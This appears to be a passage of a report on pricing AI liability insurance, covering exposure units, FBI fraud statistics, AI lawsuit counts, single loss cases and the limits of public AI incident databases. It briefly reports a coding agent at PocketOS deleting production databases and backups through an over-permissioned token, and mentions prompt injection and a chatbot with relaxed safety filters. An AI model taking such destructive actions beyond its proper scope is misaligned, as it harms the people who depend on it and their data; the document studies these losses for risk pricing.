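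Insurers may struggle to find out how much their customers use AI. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that customers resist giving insurers access to internal data, partly for fear that the insurer will use it against them in a claim dispute. One response is to base the price on use. Leung and colleagues describe aiSure, a Munich Re product that backs the performance guarantees AI providers give their customers. Its price depends on the volume of use, so the insurer receives regular usage reports. But policyholders who pay by volume have a reason to under-report it.

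Changing units later is also difficult. McClenahan warns that a change can make an insurer's earlier records unusable, and Bouska estimates that insurers would have to collect data on both the old and new units for at least a year, or contact every customer. An insurer starting now would do well to record several units, even if it charges by only one.

### Coverage cells and agent traces

Two research groups proposed more detailed units in 2026. In a coverage map dated May, Leung and colleagues paired each of 55 AI threats with each of 26 insurance products (existing types of policy and exclusions), producing 1,430 cells. Three people coded each cell according to what insurers said publicly about the threat.

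| Position | Cells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cover stated | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8% |

The map can help an insurer decide which policies to search for AI claims. But each cell describes only cover, so the 243 cells with stated cover could correspond to thousands of claims or none. Leung and colleagues coded a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract's terms might differ. They give no claim frequencies because none of the specialist AI products has a published loss history.

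The 55 threats would also make awkward classes for counting losses. Leung and colleagues say that prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads) and its indirect form almost always occur together for insurance purposes. Two claims handlers could easily file the same event under different threats. American fire insurers also had trouble with narrow classes and had to abandon their original 584.

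In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) define a unit for agents as one task for one customer, together with the trace, a log of every action the agent took. The agent must work within a defined role that limits its permissions, so that tasks are comparable. They reject pricing by model alone because the same action can cost one customer far more than another. In their illustrative customer profiles, the average value of exposed assets ranges from $2,000 for a customer whose agents mostly retrieve information to $250,000 for a financial operation.

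Xu and colleagues give each action a risk score. For coding tasks, the formula is:

Score = irreversibility × (0.35 × reach + 0.25 × uncertainty + 0.15 × timing + 0.25 × attribution)

Reach is a rescaled measure of how much the action could affect, and attribution is how well someone could prove from the logs that the agent caused the damage. An action that only reads data has an irreversibility of zero, so its score is also zero.

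In their worked example, called DataSync, an agent repairs some code and then updates a company's live database. It takes ten actions, and eight of them score zero. Editing the code scores 0.081, and updating the database, which overwrites live records without a trial run, scores 0.621. Xu and colleagues combine the average score (0.070) and the score of the riskiest action as follows:

0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290

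This converts to an estimated 22.1% probability of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The database update alone nearly quadrupled the estimated probability, which had been 5.9%. An insurer counting completed tasks would treat this one the same as a task in which the agent only read files.

The dollar figures are much less certain than they look. The conversion from score to probability starts at 4.7% even when the agent has only read files, which would imply an expected loss of about $1,400 at the same stake, yet Xu and colleagues also say that read-only actions cannot produce a claimable loss. They had no settled insurance claims to correct the conversion, so they based loss sizes on scenarios and public cases.

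In a simulated portfolio, pricing from traces instead of charging one price for the product cut the average error from $17,700 to $569. However, the simulation generated each trace from the failure probability that the method then had to estimate, so the result shows how useful traces would be if real ones were as informative. An insurer could use the idea more simply by counting tasks as the exposure and adjusting the rate for irreversible actions and the value of the assets. Xu and colleagues exclude open-ended agents, which have no comparable histories, so their unit is little help with catastrophic failures of frontier models.

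### Signs of a bad choice

A class that mixes losses with different causes can have a misleading average. Suppose an insurer files 90 chatbot errors of $500 and ten deepfake frauds of $500,000 together as "AI losses". The average is $50,450, which describes neither kind. If chatbot errors double the next year, while the number of frauds and the cost of each kind of loss stay the same, the average falls to about $26,800 and AI losses wrongly appear to be getting cheaper.

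The other warning sign is a denominator that nobody measures. McClenahan thinks the number of products in use might be the best unit for product liability, but insurers generally can't find it out. They could have the same problem with the number of AI systems in use, since many companies have lost track of their own. Bouska describes a worse case in directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against a company's managers. She lists more than a dozen factors that might affect those claims but finds no obvious unit among them, since a company with twice as many directors probably doesn't have twice the risk. She suggests this may help explain why insurers were reluctant to sell the cover.

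## Finding recorded losses from everyday AI errors and fraud

Records of everyday AI losses exist in police complaint systems, press reports, court filings and insurers' claims files. Public incident databases, which collect reports of AI failures, are another possible source. An insurer would like each source to show how many losses occurred, what they cost, whether AI caused them and how much activity produced them. The public sources each lack at least one of these, and usually more than one.

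### Fraud complaints to the FBI

The largest public count comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where victims of online crime report their losses. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) classifies 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893,346,472 (4.3% of the total). The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

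IC3 gives each complaint one crime type, such as investment fraud, and can then add a descriptor for tracking. The AI descriptor means that the "information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The count depends on what victims write, and nobody has to establish that the criminal used AI. It misses victims who took a cloned voice for a real one, because they will not mention AI, and it probably includes victims who put money into a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI, even if the criminals used none.

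Recorded losses from AI-related investment fraud came to $632 million, while those from investment fraud as a whole exceeded $8.6 billion. The FBI takes the gap as evidence that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* calls an undercount almost certain. Both may well be right, but the gap can't prove it, because it would be just as large if criminals committed most investment fraud without AI.

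The types of fraud differ a great deal in size. The averages and shares below come from dividing the FBI's totals.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Average | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,100 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,100 | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | $33,900 | 0.9% |
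| Confidence or romance | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,400 | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,200 | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 | 2.4% |

A company's crime insurer would be most interested in business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. The 135 AI-related complaints of this type averaged $224,100 in losses, compared with about $123,000 for all such complaints. AI may help criminals steal larger sums, but companies may also investigate large thefts more closely and so be more likely to find and mention AI. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, but it mostly hits private savers, whom a company's crime policy would not cover.

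The crime types in the FBI's AI tables add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million. The other 8,868 complaints, 40% of the total, have no listed type, so an insurer could not match them to a kind of policy. The types may be missing because analysts review complaints only "as appropriate".

The figures also don't yet show a trend, because IC3 did not track AI before 2025. If the 2026 count is higher, some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising deepfakes. And the FBI has no measure of exposure that suits an insurer. It compares states by complaints per 100,000 residents, but a crime insurer would want the number or value of payments companies made.

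### The Arup fraud

Arup, a British engineering firm, lost about $25.6 million in 2024 after an employee joined a video call in which every other participant was fake, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Ross (2026) reports for S&P Global that the employee, who worked in Hong Kong, thought he was speaking to the company's chief financial officer. The record is unusually complete because it includes the sum, the method and the victim, but a single case can't show how often such frauds occur.

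The Arup loss shows how much one fraud can change an average. It was 85% as large as the total losses from AI-related business email compromise that victims reported to IC3 in 2025. Adding it to that year's complaints would have raised the average loss per complaint from about $224,000 to $411,000.

An insurer might record a much smaller loss from a similar fraud. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover may have only $500,000 of it available for AI claims. Under that policy, the insurer would pay only $500,000 of a loss the size of Arup's, or 2% of the money stolen. Claims handlers would need to record the full loss as well as the payment, or the insurer would underestimate what a policy with a higher limit should cost.

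### Errors by chatbots, search summaries and agents

The best-known chatbot loss amounted to part of one passenger's fare. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot wrongly told the passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. A tribunal ordered the airline to honour the discount, as AI Central's *The coverage gap* recounts. The case is on public record only because the passenger and the airline did not settle.

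Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, claims far more from Google. Google's AI Overview, an AI-written summary above search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River says it lost $25 million of sales in 2024 and wants more than $110 million in damages, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading Google's claims about the company.

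The $150,000 is the value of a contract, not the profit Wolf River would have made on it. To support the $25 million, the company must also show that customers left because of the summary. The $110 million is the amount it is asking for, more than four times the lost sales, and a court may award a very different amount. In January 2026 the case was still at a procedural stage. A federal judge ruled that Google had moved it out of state court too late, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reported.

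Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, has since made a similar claim. He is suing Google for at least $1.5 million over an AI Overview that, he says, falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. He alleges that a First Nation cancelled his concert after seeing the overview. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claims. The two suits suggest that losses from false summaries about people and businesses recur, but it may take years to learn what each one costs.

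In April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the company's production databases using an access token with too many permissions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, and that the most recent surviving copy was three months old. The cause is fairly clear because the founder described the incident publicly, but the magazine's account does not include the cost of rebuilding the data or the value of the business lost in the meantime.

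An analyst should keep losses, demands and payments in separate columns, as follows.

| Case | Loss suffered or alleged | Sum demanded | Payment reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | A discount on one fare | The discount | A tribunal ordered the airline to honour it |
| Arup | $25.6 million stolen | None reported | No insurance payment reported |
| Wolf River | $25 million of sales, according to the company | More than $110 million | None reported |
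| Ashley MacIsaac | A cancelled concert and damage to his reputation | At least $1.5 million | None reported |
| PocketOS | Databases and backups, with no price given | None reported | None reported |

The demands total more than $111 million, nearly all of it from Wolf River, but the reported payments total only the amount of a fare discount.

Press summaries can also misstate the cause of a loss. In the Arup case, criminals made the deepfakes and Arup's staff approved the transfer. Yet AI Central groups it with the Air Canada and Wolf River cases and concludes that, in all three, an AI system's output created liability for the company that deployed it, with no human decision involved. A loss record built from such summaries could list a theft as an AI error.

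### Counting lawsuits

The most widely quoted figure on AI litigation is a 978% rise in US lawsuits over generative AI from 2021 to 2025. It comes from data compiled by Testudo, a start-up that sells AI liability insurance. Hill and Pocock published it in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* (2026), a report for the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, written in association with Testudo and MIT. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) adds that the total passed 700 between 2020 and 2025, and that annual growth rose from 59% in 2023–24 to 137% in 2024–25.

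Neither Risk & Insurance nor CSIS, which also quotes the 978%, gives the number of suits in the base year, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. A 978% rise means that the final number is 10.78 times the first. If the rise compares suits filed in each year, and filings never fell from one year to the next, there were about 30 to 35 in 2021 and 330 to 370 in 2025. CSIS, however, describes the growth as cumulative, which would mean about 65 suits by the end of 2021 (700 divided by 10.78). *Gallagher Re* (2026), a summary on the insurance site Captive.com, dates the same rise from 2020.

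Either way, the count begins with dozens of suits about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Testudo must define generative AI litigation quite broadly. The three categories that Risk & Insurance lists make up only a third of the suits: patent infringement (11.9%), copyright infringement (11.2%) and personal injury claims tied to privacy and the misuse of personal data (10.2%). An insurer also can't learn from a patent dispute how often a chatbot gives a wrong answer.

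Other organisations count different things and get very different totals.

| Compiler | What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Testudo | US generative-AI lawsuits, 2020–2025 | Over 700 |
| Armilla, an AI insurer | US cases and enforcement actions involving AI since 2012 | 189 |
| JD Supra, a legal publisher | AI cases in federal district courts, 2022 to early 2026 | 168 |
| Copyright Alliance | Copyright owners' infringement suits against AI companies | Over 70 |
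| Stanford Law School and Cornerstone Research | Investor class actions with AI-related claims, 2021 to mid-2025 | 48 |

Armilla's figure comes from its own database, which it describes in *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk*. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) relays the federal count, in which filings rose 327%, from 22 in 2024 to 94 in 2025. Testudo's increase for the same period was 137%. OpenAI was a defendant in 71 of the 168 federal cases. Much of that record therefore concerns one developer, whereas most insurance customers are ordinary companies that use AI.

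Testudo's count does agree with another source on copyright suits. Testudo's copyright share, 11.2% of 700, is about 78 suits, and Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* puts the number at over 70. This comparison doesn't check the other 89% of Testudo's count.

The count by Stanford Law School and the consultancy Cornerstone Research is the closest of these to an academic one. Bloomberg Law's *AI Big Dollar Suits Dominate Data on New Investor Class Actions* (2025) reports 21 AI-related investor suits from 2021 to 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. The count has a clear definition and a known base, but it covers a different kind of loss. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the increase was driven by accusations of "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI could do. Insurers that cover directors and officers should follow these suits closely,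 but the AI itself need not have failed in any of them.

A lawsuit also may not lead to a large loss, because the defendant may win or settle for a small sum. Multiplying the number of suits by the amounts demanded would therefore greatly overstate the cost. But a liability insurer may pay for lawyers even when the plaintiff has a weak case. Testudo's policy concentrates on defending customers against litigation, so a rise in filings matters to Testudo before any court decides a case.

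### The $1.5 billion settlement

In September 2025 Anthropic signed a $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had sued it for pirating about half a million books to train its chatbot, Claude, as Ross reports. That is roughly $3,000 a book. Such cases become so large because American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, and a class action can cover thousands or millions of works, according to Mondaq's *Gen AI Class Action Key Decisions and Trends in 2025* (2025). At the maximum, damages for half a million books would come to $75 billion.

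One payment of this size would distort the average. If Testudo's count were exactly 700 suits and the other 699 eventually cost $200,000 each (an invented figure), the average including Anthropic's payment would be about $2.3 million, nearly 12 times the cost of each other suit. An insurer that used that average to price cover for a shop's chatbot would charge far too much. Actuaries normally cap very large losses when calculating an average and add a separate charge for them.

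Even a separate charge would need care, because the claim concerned how Anthropic obtained its training data, and a shop that only runs a chatbot does not collect training data. The settlement should be counted with developers' copyright losses rather than with losses from wrong answers. It may not appear in insurers' claims files at all, since Anthropic agreed to pay from its own balance sheet, according to CSIS.

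### What insurers' claims files could add

Insurers that sell AI cover could have the best records, because they know who their customers are and what they paid for. Armilla launched an AI insurance product in 2025 with the backing of Chaucer and Axis Capital, and Testudo followed in January 2026. CFC, a specialist insurer, wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026, according to CSIS. But when Leung and colleagues mapped the market in May 2026, none of the specialist AI products had a published loss history. The number of policies and their limits show how much risk insurers will accept, but they can't substitute for claims data.

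The insurer HSB launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. AI Central describes the examples HSB used, such as a chatbot's installation guide that causes water damage. HSB based these scenarios on claims it anticipates. They help customers understand the cover but aren't evidence of how often such losses occur.

Ordinary insurers probably have more experience of AI claims than the specialists do. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told Ross that traditional underwriters are paying claims while "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand". He did not say how many claims or how much they paid. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurance covers fall under policies that neither include nor exclude them explicitly, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan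 Times. If that is right, the specialists will hold only a small part of the record for some time, even if they record everything carefully.

Exclusions could reduce what ordinary insurers learn about AI losses. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to CSIS. By October 2026, the Insurance Services Office was considering further optional exclusions for AI agents, according to the Wall Street Journal article. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI was a "backward step", and it plans to recommend that clients look for another insurer if theirs imposes such exclusions. If clients follow that advice, their claims will move to other insurers and remain on record.

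### The case for starting to learn now

Specialist insurers can make a good case that everyday losses are enough to start with. Victims reported more than 22,000 AI-related frauds to one American agency in one year. There are hundreds of lawsuits, and the number has grown quickly. An insurer can sell policies before its pricing is settled, as the boiler insurers did. It can offer low limits, ask customers how they use AI and correct its prices as claims arrive.

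Selling policies also gives an insurer information about companies that use AI and never have a claim. Testudo sets a price based on the customer's model provider, what the customer uses the model for and its type of business. If it recorded these details with every claim, it could compare how often different uses of AI lead to losses. An analyst with a list of 700 lawsuits could not do this, because the list leaves out companies that were never sued.

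Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies at $5,000 each, with a limit of $500,000 (all invented figures). Ten claims at the full limit would use up the $5 million of premium. The insurer could lose money after paying its other costs, but ten well-documented cases and a known exposure of 1,000 company-years would give it a much better basis for setting its next price.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist add in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers can audit customers, fund research and develop standards without waiting for claims, and that they have a financial reason to measure risk accurately. Policies for AI risks often rely on simulated tests of a system's error rate, according to the Wall Street Journal article. An insurer could start from those results and correct them as claims come in. An executive at the broker Gallagher Re, quoted by The Royal Gazette, presented lawsuit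 counts and stress tests as alternatives, but an insurer could use both.

The people making this case have a commercial interest in it. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops standards, audits and risk models for insurers, and Trout was consulting for it. Testudo's lawsuit figures make the insurance it sells more attractive. Insurers have some reason to avoid optimism, since they lose money if they set prices too low. That reason is weaker when a start-up sells the policy and a larger company pays most of the claims.

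The argument also depends on losses occurring separately. In the invented portfolio, a fault in one widely used model could affect 100 customers and cost $50 million, ten times the year's premium. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some insurers therefore exclude failures that affect many customers at once. These exclusions let insurers afford to learn from small claims, but their records will then contain no payments for the events they fear most.

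Insurers may also learn slowly. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they wrote the first cyber policies 25 years ago and needed a decade of claims to settle what the words meant, and AI wording is only in its second year. While the meaning of a policy is in dispute, an insurer may know that a loss occurred but not whether it owes anything. Trout and colleagues concede that good risk models for frontier systems do not yet exist, but their case is much stronger for chatbot errors and payment fraud, where an insurer can limit each claim and expect many of them.

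### How the sources compare

An insurer choosing among these records could rate them as follows. "Frequency" means how well a source counts losses, before any adjustment for exposure.

| Source | Frequency | Known cost | Known cause | Known exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints | Good for reported fraud, with one year of data | Good, though victims report the sums themselves | Weak, because a mention of AI is enough | None suited to insurance |
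| Press accounts of single cases | Poor, because reporters choose unusual cases | Good for Arup, poor for PocketOS | Usually good | None |
| Lawsuit counts | Fair, but definitions vary widely | Poor until cases end | Mixed, because many suits do not involve an AI error | None |
| The Anthropic settlement | None, as a single event | Very good | Good, but specific to training data | None |
| Specialist insurers' claims files | Potentially good, with no published history as of May 2026 | Good up to the policy limit | Good if claims handlers record it | Good, if customers report their use of AI |

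Exposure data are the weakest, except in automated driving, where companies record both crashes and miles driven. For payment fraud, a crime insurer can at least compare its claims with the number of companies it insures.

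## Testing whether a public incident database can serve as loss data

Several organisations publish lists of AI incidents, meaning reported events in which an AI system caused, contributed to or nearly caused harm. The lists are free and growing, and they help insurers find out what can go wrong, including failures that many have yet to see in a claim. But an actuary could not set a price from them, because they seldom give the cost of an incident and don't show how much the AI system was used.

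### How the main databases work

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020. People submit reports, mostly news stories, and editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for the event to count. The database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's annual review of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses software to search the news in several languages and group stories into incidents. AIM recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than AIID had for all of 2025. It also tracks hazards, meaning potential dangers.

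AIAAIC stands for "AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies", and a controversy doesn't necessarily cost anyone money. The database held 575 incidents in March 2023, according to *AI for All* (2024). A later paper, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), counted 424 American incidents, or 46.9% of the list, which implies a total of about 900.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that MIT's AI Incident Tracker annotates AIID's entries. The tracker could give an insurer more detail about the same incidents, but the insurer shouldn't treat it as a separate list.

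| Database | How entries get in | Fields include | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | People submit reports and editors review them | Title, summary, date, parties involved, news links | 362 for 2025 |
| AIM | Software collects news stories | Date, industry, type of harm, who suffered it | 435 for January 2026 |
| AIAAIC | People review and classify cases | Title, summary, year, country, sector, operator, developer, technology, news links | About 900 in a paper from January 2025 |
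| MIT tracker | It takes them from AIID | Annotations to AIID's entries | None separate from AIID's |

All four count events and attach news stories as evidence. The yearly totals are provisional because AIID's editors keep adding incidents to past years. Insurers face the same problem with claims that arrive late. Editors have had a year longer to add incidents to the 2024 total than to the 2025 total, so the 55% rise between them may turn out to be too low.

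### Four incidents from 2025

An actuary would want an incident list to give costs, exposure and causes, as with the other public records. It would also need the date of each incident, a consistent rule about what to include and some protection against duplicates.

The first three incidents below are examples from Stanford HAI. The fourth is an AIAAIC entry discussed in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI incidents involving children.

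| Incident | Date given | Cause | What an insurer could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to deceive his fans | March 2025, when he spoke out about it | Criminals using AI | A scenario for fraud cover |
| Fake websites imitated the bankrupt retailer Joann Fabrics and collected card details | August 2025, though the bankruptcy was in January | Fraud, probably with AI's help | A warning for insurers of banks and retailers |
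| Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler | July 2025 | An update had relaxed its safety filters | A scenario for media liability cover |
| A weapons detector at a school mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and police handcuffed a student | 2025 | A detection error, with no human check before the police response | A control to require, namely human confirmation |

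None of the four accounts includes a figure for the total loss. Some of Jin Dong's fans sent money to the fraudsters. In the best-known case, a woman nearly divorced her husband, but the account doesn't include how much she paid, if anything. An insurer could use the story to explain a fraud policy to customers, but couldn't enter it in a table of losses.

The fields that *AI for All* lists for AIID and AIAAIC do not include cost either, so researchers have to look for it elsewhere and may not find it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in filings to the US securities regulator. When a filing did not mention the relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost.

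The accounts don't measure exposure either. For the weapons detector, an insurer would want the number of schools using it, or better still the number of bags it had scanned. Companies rarely publish such figures. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) states that for most types of AI harm, data on use either don't exist or aren't public.

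### Uncertain causes and dates

In the Joann Fabrics case, security experts said that AI makes fraudulent websites like the ones used much easier to build. This makes AI a likely tool, but does not show that these criminals used it. An insurer could record the case as fraud with some confidence, but not as AI fraud.

Causes are even harder to establish when an AI agent does the damage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that AIID and AIM do not collect activity logs, details of the system or information about the tools it used, so analysts have to assign broad labels from public reports. One classification attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", which gives an insurer little idea of what the developer did wrong or how to prevent a recurrence. After reviewing more than 750 incidents, AIID's editors concluded in *Lessons for Editors of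 AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable.

Jiao and colleagues measured how much this uncertainty affects classification. Two researchers separately coded 1,331 incidents involving children, and the team measured their agreement on a random sample of 150 using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. Researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions.

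The coders agreed least on a few distinctions, including the one between improper and malicious use. That distinction matters to an insurer, who would normally look to a crime policy for malicious use and a liability policy for a careless mistake. In 112 of the 1,331 incidents (8.4%), the reports gave too little detail to identify the kind of harm the child had suffered. The results might be better for payment fraud, where the harm is clearer, but Jiao and colleagues did not test that.

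Dates were also a problem. AIM supplied full dates, but the researchers had only a year for incidents from AIID and AIAAIC, and one AIAAIC record covered several years. They therefore analysed everything by year. An insurer needs a more exact date to match a loss to a policy and to the version of the model in use at the time. It also needs the date of the loss itself, which in the Jin Dong case would have been some time before he spoke about it.

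### What the compilers include

People apply the databases' inclusion rules differently. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* identifies three listed incidents that may not qualify as AI incidents, depending on the definition. The databases also differ greatly in how many incidents they collect. Of the 1,331 incidents in Jiao and colleagues' study, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. The researchers had removed duplicates, so these are not full counts for each database, but any estimate of frequency would still depend heavily on which database was used.

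The press has the largest influence on which incidents enter AIID. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) argues that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, that only a very small fraction of the incidents they report reach AIID, and that nearly all of those reports are in English. A shop's chatbot misstating a refund deadline is neither surprising nor controversial. Losses from such errors are therefore among the least likely to appear, although insurers could learn from them most easily because they are common and small.

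As in the lawsuit counts, the companies that appear most often are not typical insurance customers. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Tesla had the most AIID incidents of any company deploying AI, with 39, followed by Facebook with 36. The deployer was unknown in another 23 incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

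The number of news stories attached to an incident in AIID is an unreliable measure of how serious the incident was. AIID's founders expected the number to show public interest, but *From Incidents to Insights* reports that a single prolific contributor often submits many of the stories for an incident. One such contributor described stopping the search when new articles added nothing or when time ran out.

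### When one entry is not one loss

Duplicates are a manageable problem. Trout and colleagues checked a database of 415 AI lawsuits by comparing the plaintiffs, defendants and facts of each case. They found four disputes that appeared twice, including a defamation suit against OpenAI that had separate entries for its state and federal filings. Removing the duplicate entries cut the total by about 1%.

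Errors are much larger when a single entry represents many harms. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how often chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought support. They used a language model to find matching entries in AIID and estimate how many such conversations each one represented.

| Year | Matching entries | Conversations they represent |
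|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 12 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of conversations rose at least 5,000-fold. Six of the 12 entries for 2025 concerned individual people, so nearly all of the estimate must come from the other six. Three of those, including a statement by OpenAI about its users, each covered many cases. The remaining three reported safety tests in which researchers provoked the harmful answers.

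Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a minimum, reasoning that actual harm can't be lower than recorded harm. That is sensible for confirmed cases, but the safety tests weaken it slightly, because a tester is not a user in distress. Insurers should read the entries before adding them up, because one entry may represent thousands of possible claims and another none.

### Why a count can rise

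Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that affect any count of incidents: how much people use AI, how often it causes harm per use, and how likely someone is to report the harm. Suppose a database grows from 200 incidents to 300 in a year. Any one of the three could account for the whole increase.

| Situation | Uses of AI | Harms per million uses | Share recorded | Incidents recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
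| First year | 1 billion | 2 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, with more use | 1.5 billion | 2 | 10% | 300 |
| Second year, with more harm per use | 1 billion | 3 | 10% | 300 |
| Second year, with more press attention | 1 billion | 2 | 15% | 300 |

An insurer that charged per use would need to raise its rate only if AI had become more harmful per use. If the press had simply paid more attention, the risk would not have changed.

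Trout and colleagues tried to separate use from harm by building an index of each. The incident index drew on AIID, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and the use index drew on the number of users, messages, computing activity and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80%, which would suggest the technology is becoming more reliable.

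Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation with one or two data sources removed, and the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions. This test can show whether the result depends on a single source, but not whether the sources share a bias. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press covers a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine. Their ratio in 2025 was 19.6% of its 2023 level. If the share of incidents recorded had also fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level, the true rate would be about the same as in 2023.

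Another comparison was within a single company, OpenAI. From 2024 to 2025, its content moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold while daily messages rose 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. OpenAI may have become better at detecting misuse, which would hide some improvement. Many of these actions also stopped harm before it happened, so an insurer would not count them as losses.

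A survey can avoid some of these problems because it also covers companies where nothing went wrong. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders about AI incidents at their own organisations. The share reporting any was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The proportion of affected organisations therefore stayed the same while AIID's count grew by 55%, though those affected may have had more incidents each. The survey does not give the cost of the incidents, but if it were repeated every year with a question about cost, insurers could learn more about frequency from it than from any of the databases.

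### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

If two lists of the same kind of incident overlap, an analyst can estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If 15% of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about 15% of all the fish in the lake.

Suppose one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 30 appear in both. The second database has found 30 of the first one's 200 incidents, or 15%. If it has also found 15% of all incidents, its 150 incidents imply a total of 1,000:

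Estimated total = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain 320 different incidents (200 + 150 − 30), so if the total is about 1,000, about 680 are missing from both. The estimated total is rough because an overlap of 30 is small. The usual formula for sampling error gives a range of about 700 to 1,250. The estimate would also rise to 1,500 if the analyst failed to recognise ten of the 30 shared incidents because the databases described them differently.

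The method also assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Databases that rely on the same newspapers break this assumption, partly because neither can include an incident that the newspapers ignored. The estimate of 1,000 then covers only the incidents that newspapers reported. If they reported one in four, the true total would be 4,000.

Second, compilers are more likely to notice prominent stories. Suppose newspapers reported 1,000 incidents, of which 100 made the front page. The two lists might then overlap as follows.

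| Incidents | On the first list | On the second list | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on the front page | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| 900 on inside pages | 120 | 90 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 60 |

The lists are the same length as before but now share 60 incidents, so the estimate is 200 × 150 ÷ 60, or 500. This is half the number of incidents that newspapers reported and less than half of the true total.

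AIID and AIM both depend mainly on news reports, so an estimate of total incidents based on their overlap would probably be too low for both reasons. Comparing AIID with MIT's tracker would be pointless because every incident in the tracker comes from AIID, so the formula would put the number of missing incidents at zero.

Insurers' claims files would make a better second list, because a company can make a claim without any press coverage. An insurer could check how many of its own AI claims appear in AIID. If two out of 100 did, it would have a first estimate of how few AI losses the press covers, at least among customers like its own. The method still can't count harms that have no chance of appearing on any list.

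### Using incidents to check severity and categories

Xu and colleagues proposed pricing insurance for AI agents from a log of the agents' actions. Because they had no insurance claims data, they used public incidents to check their model's loss categories and its assumed loss sizes, but not to estimate how often agents fail.

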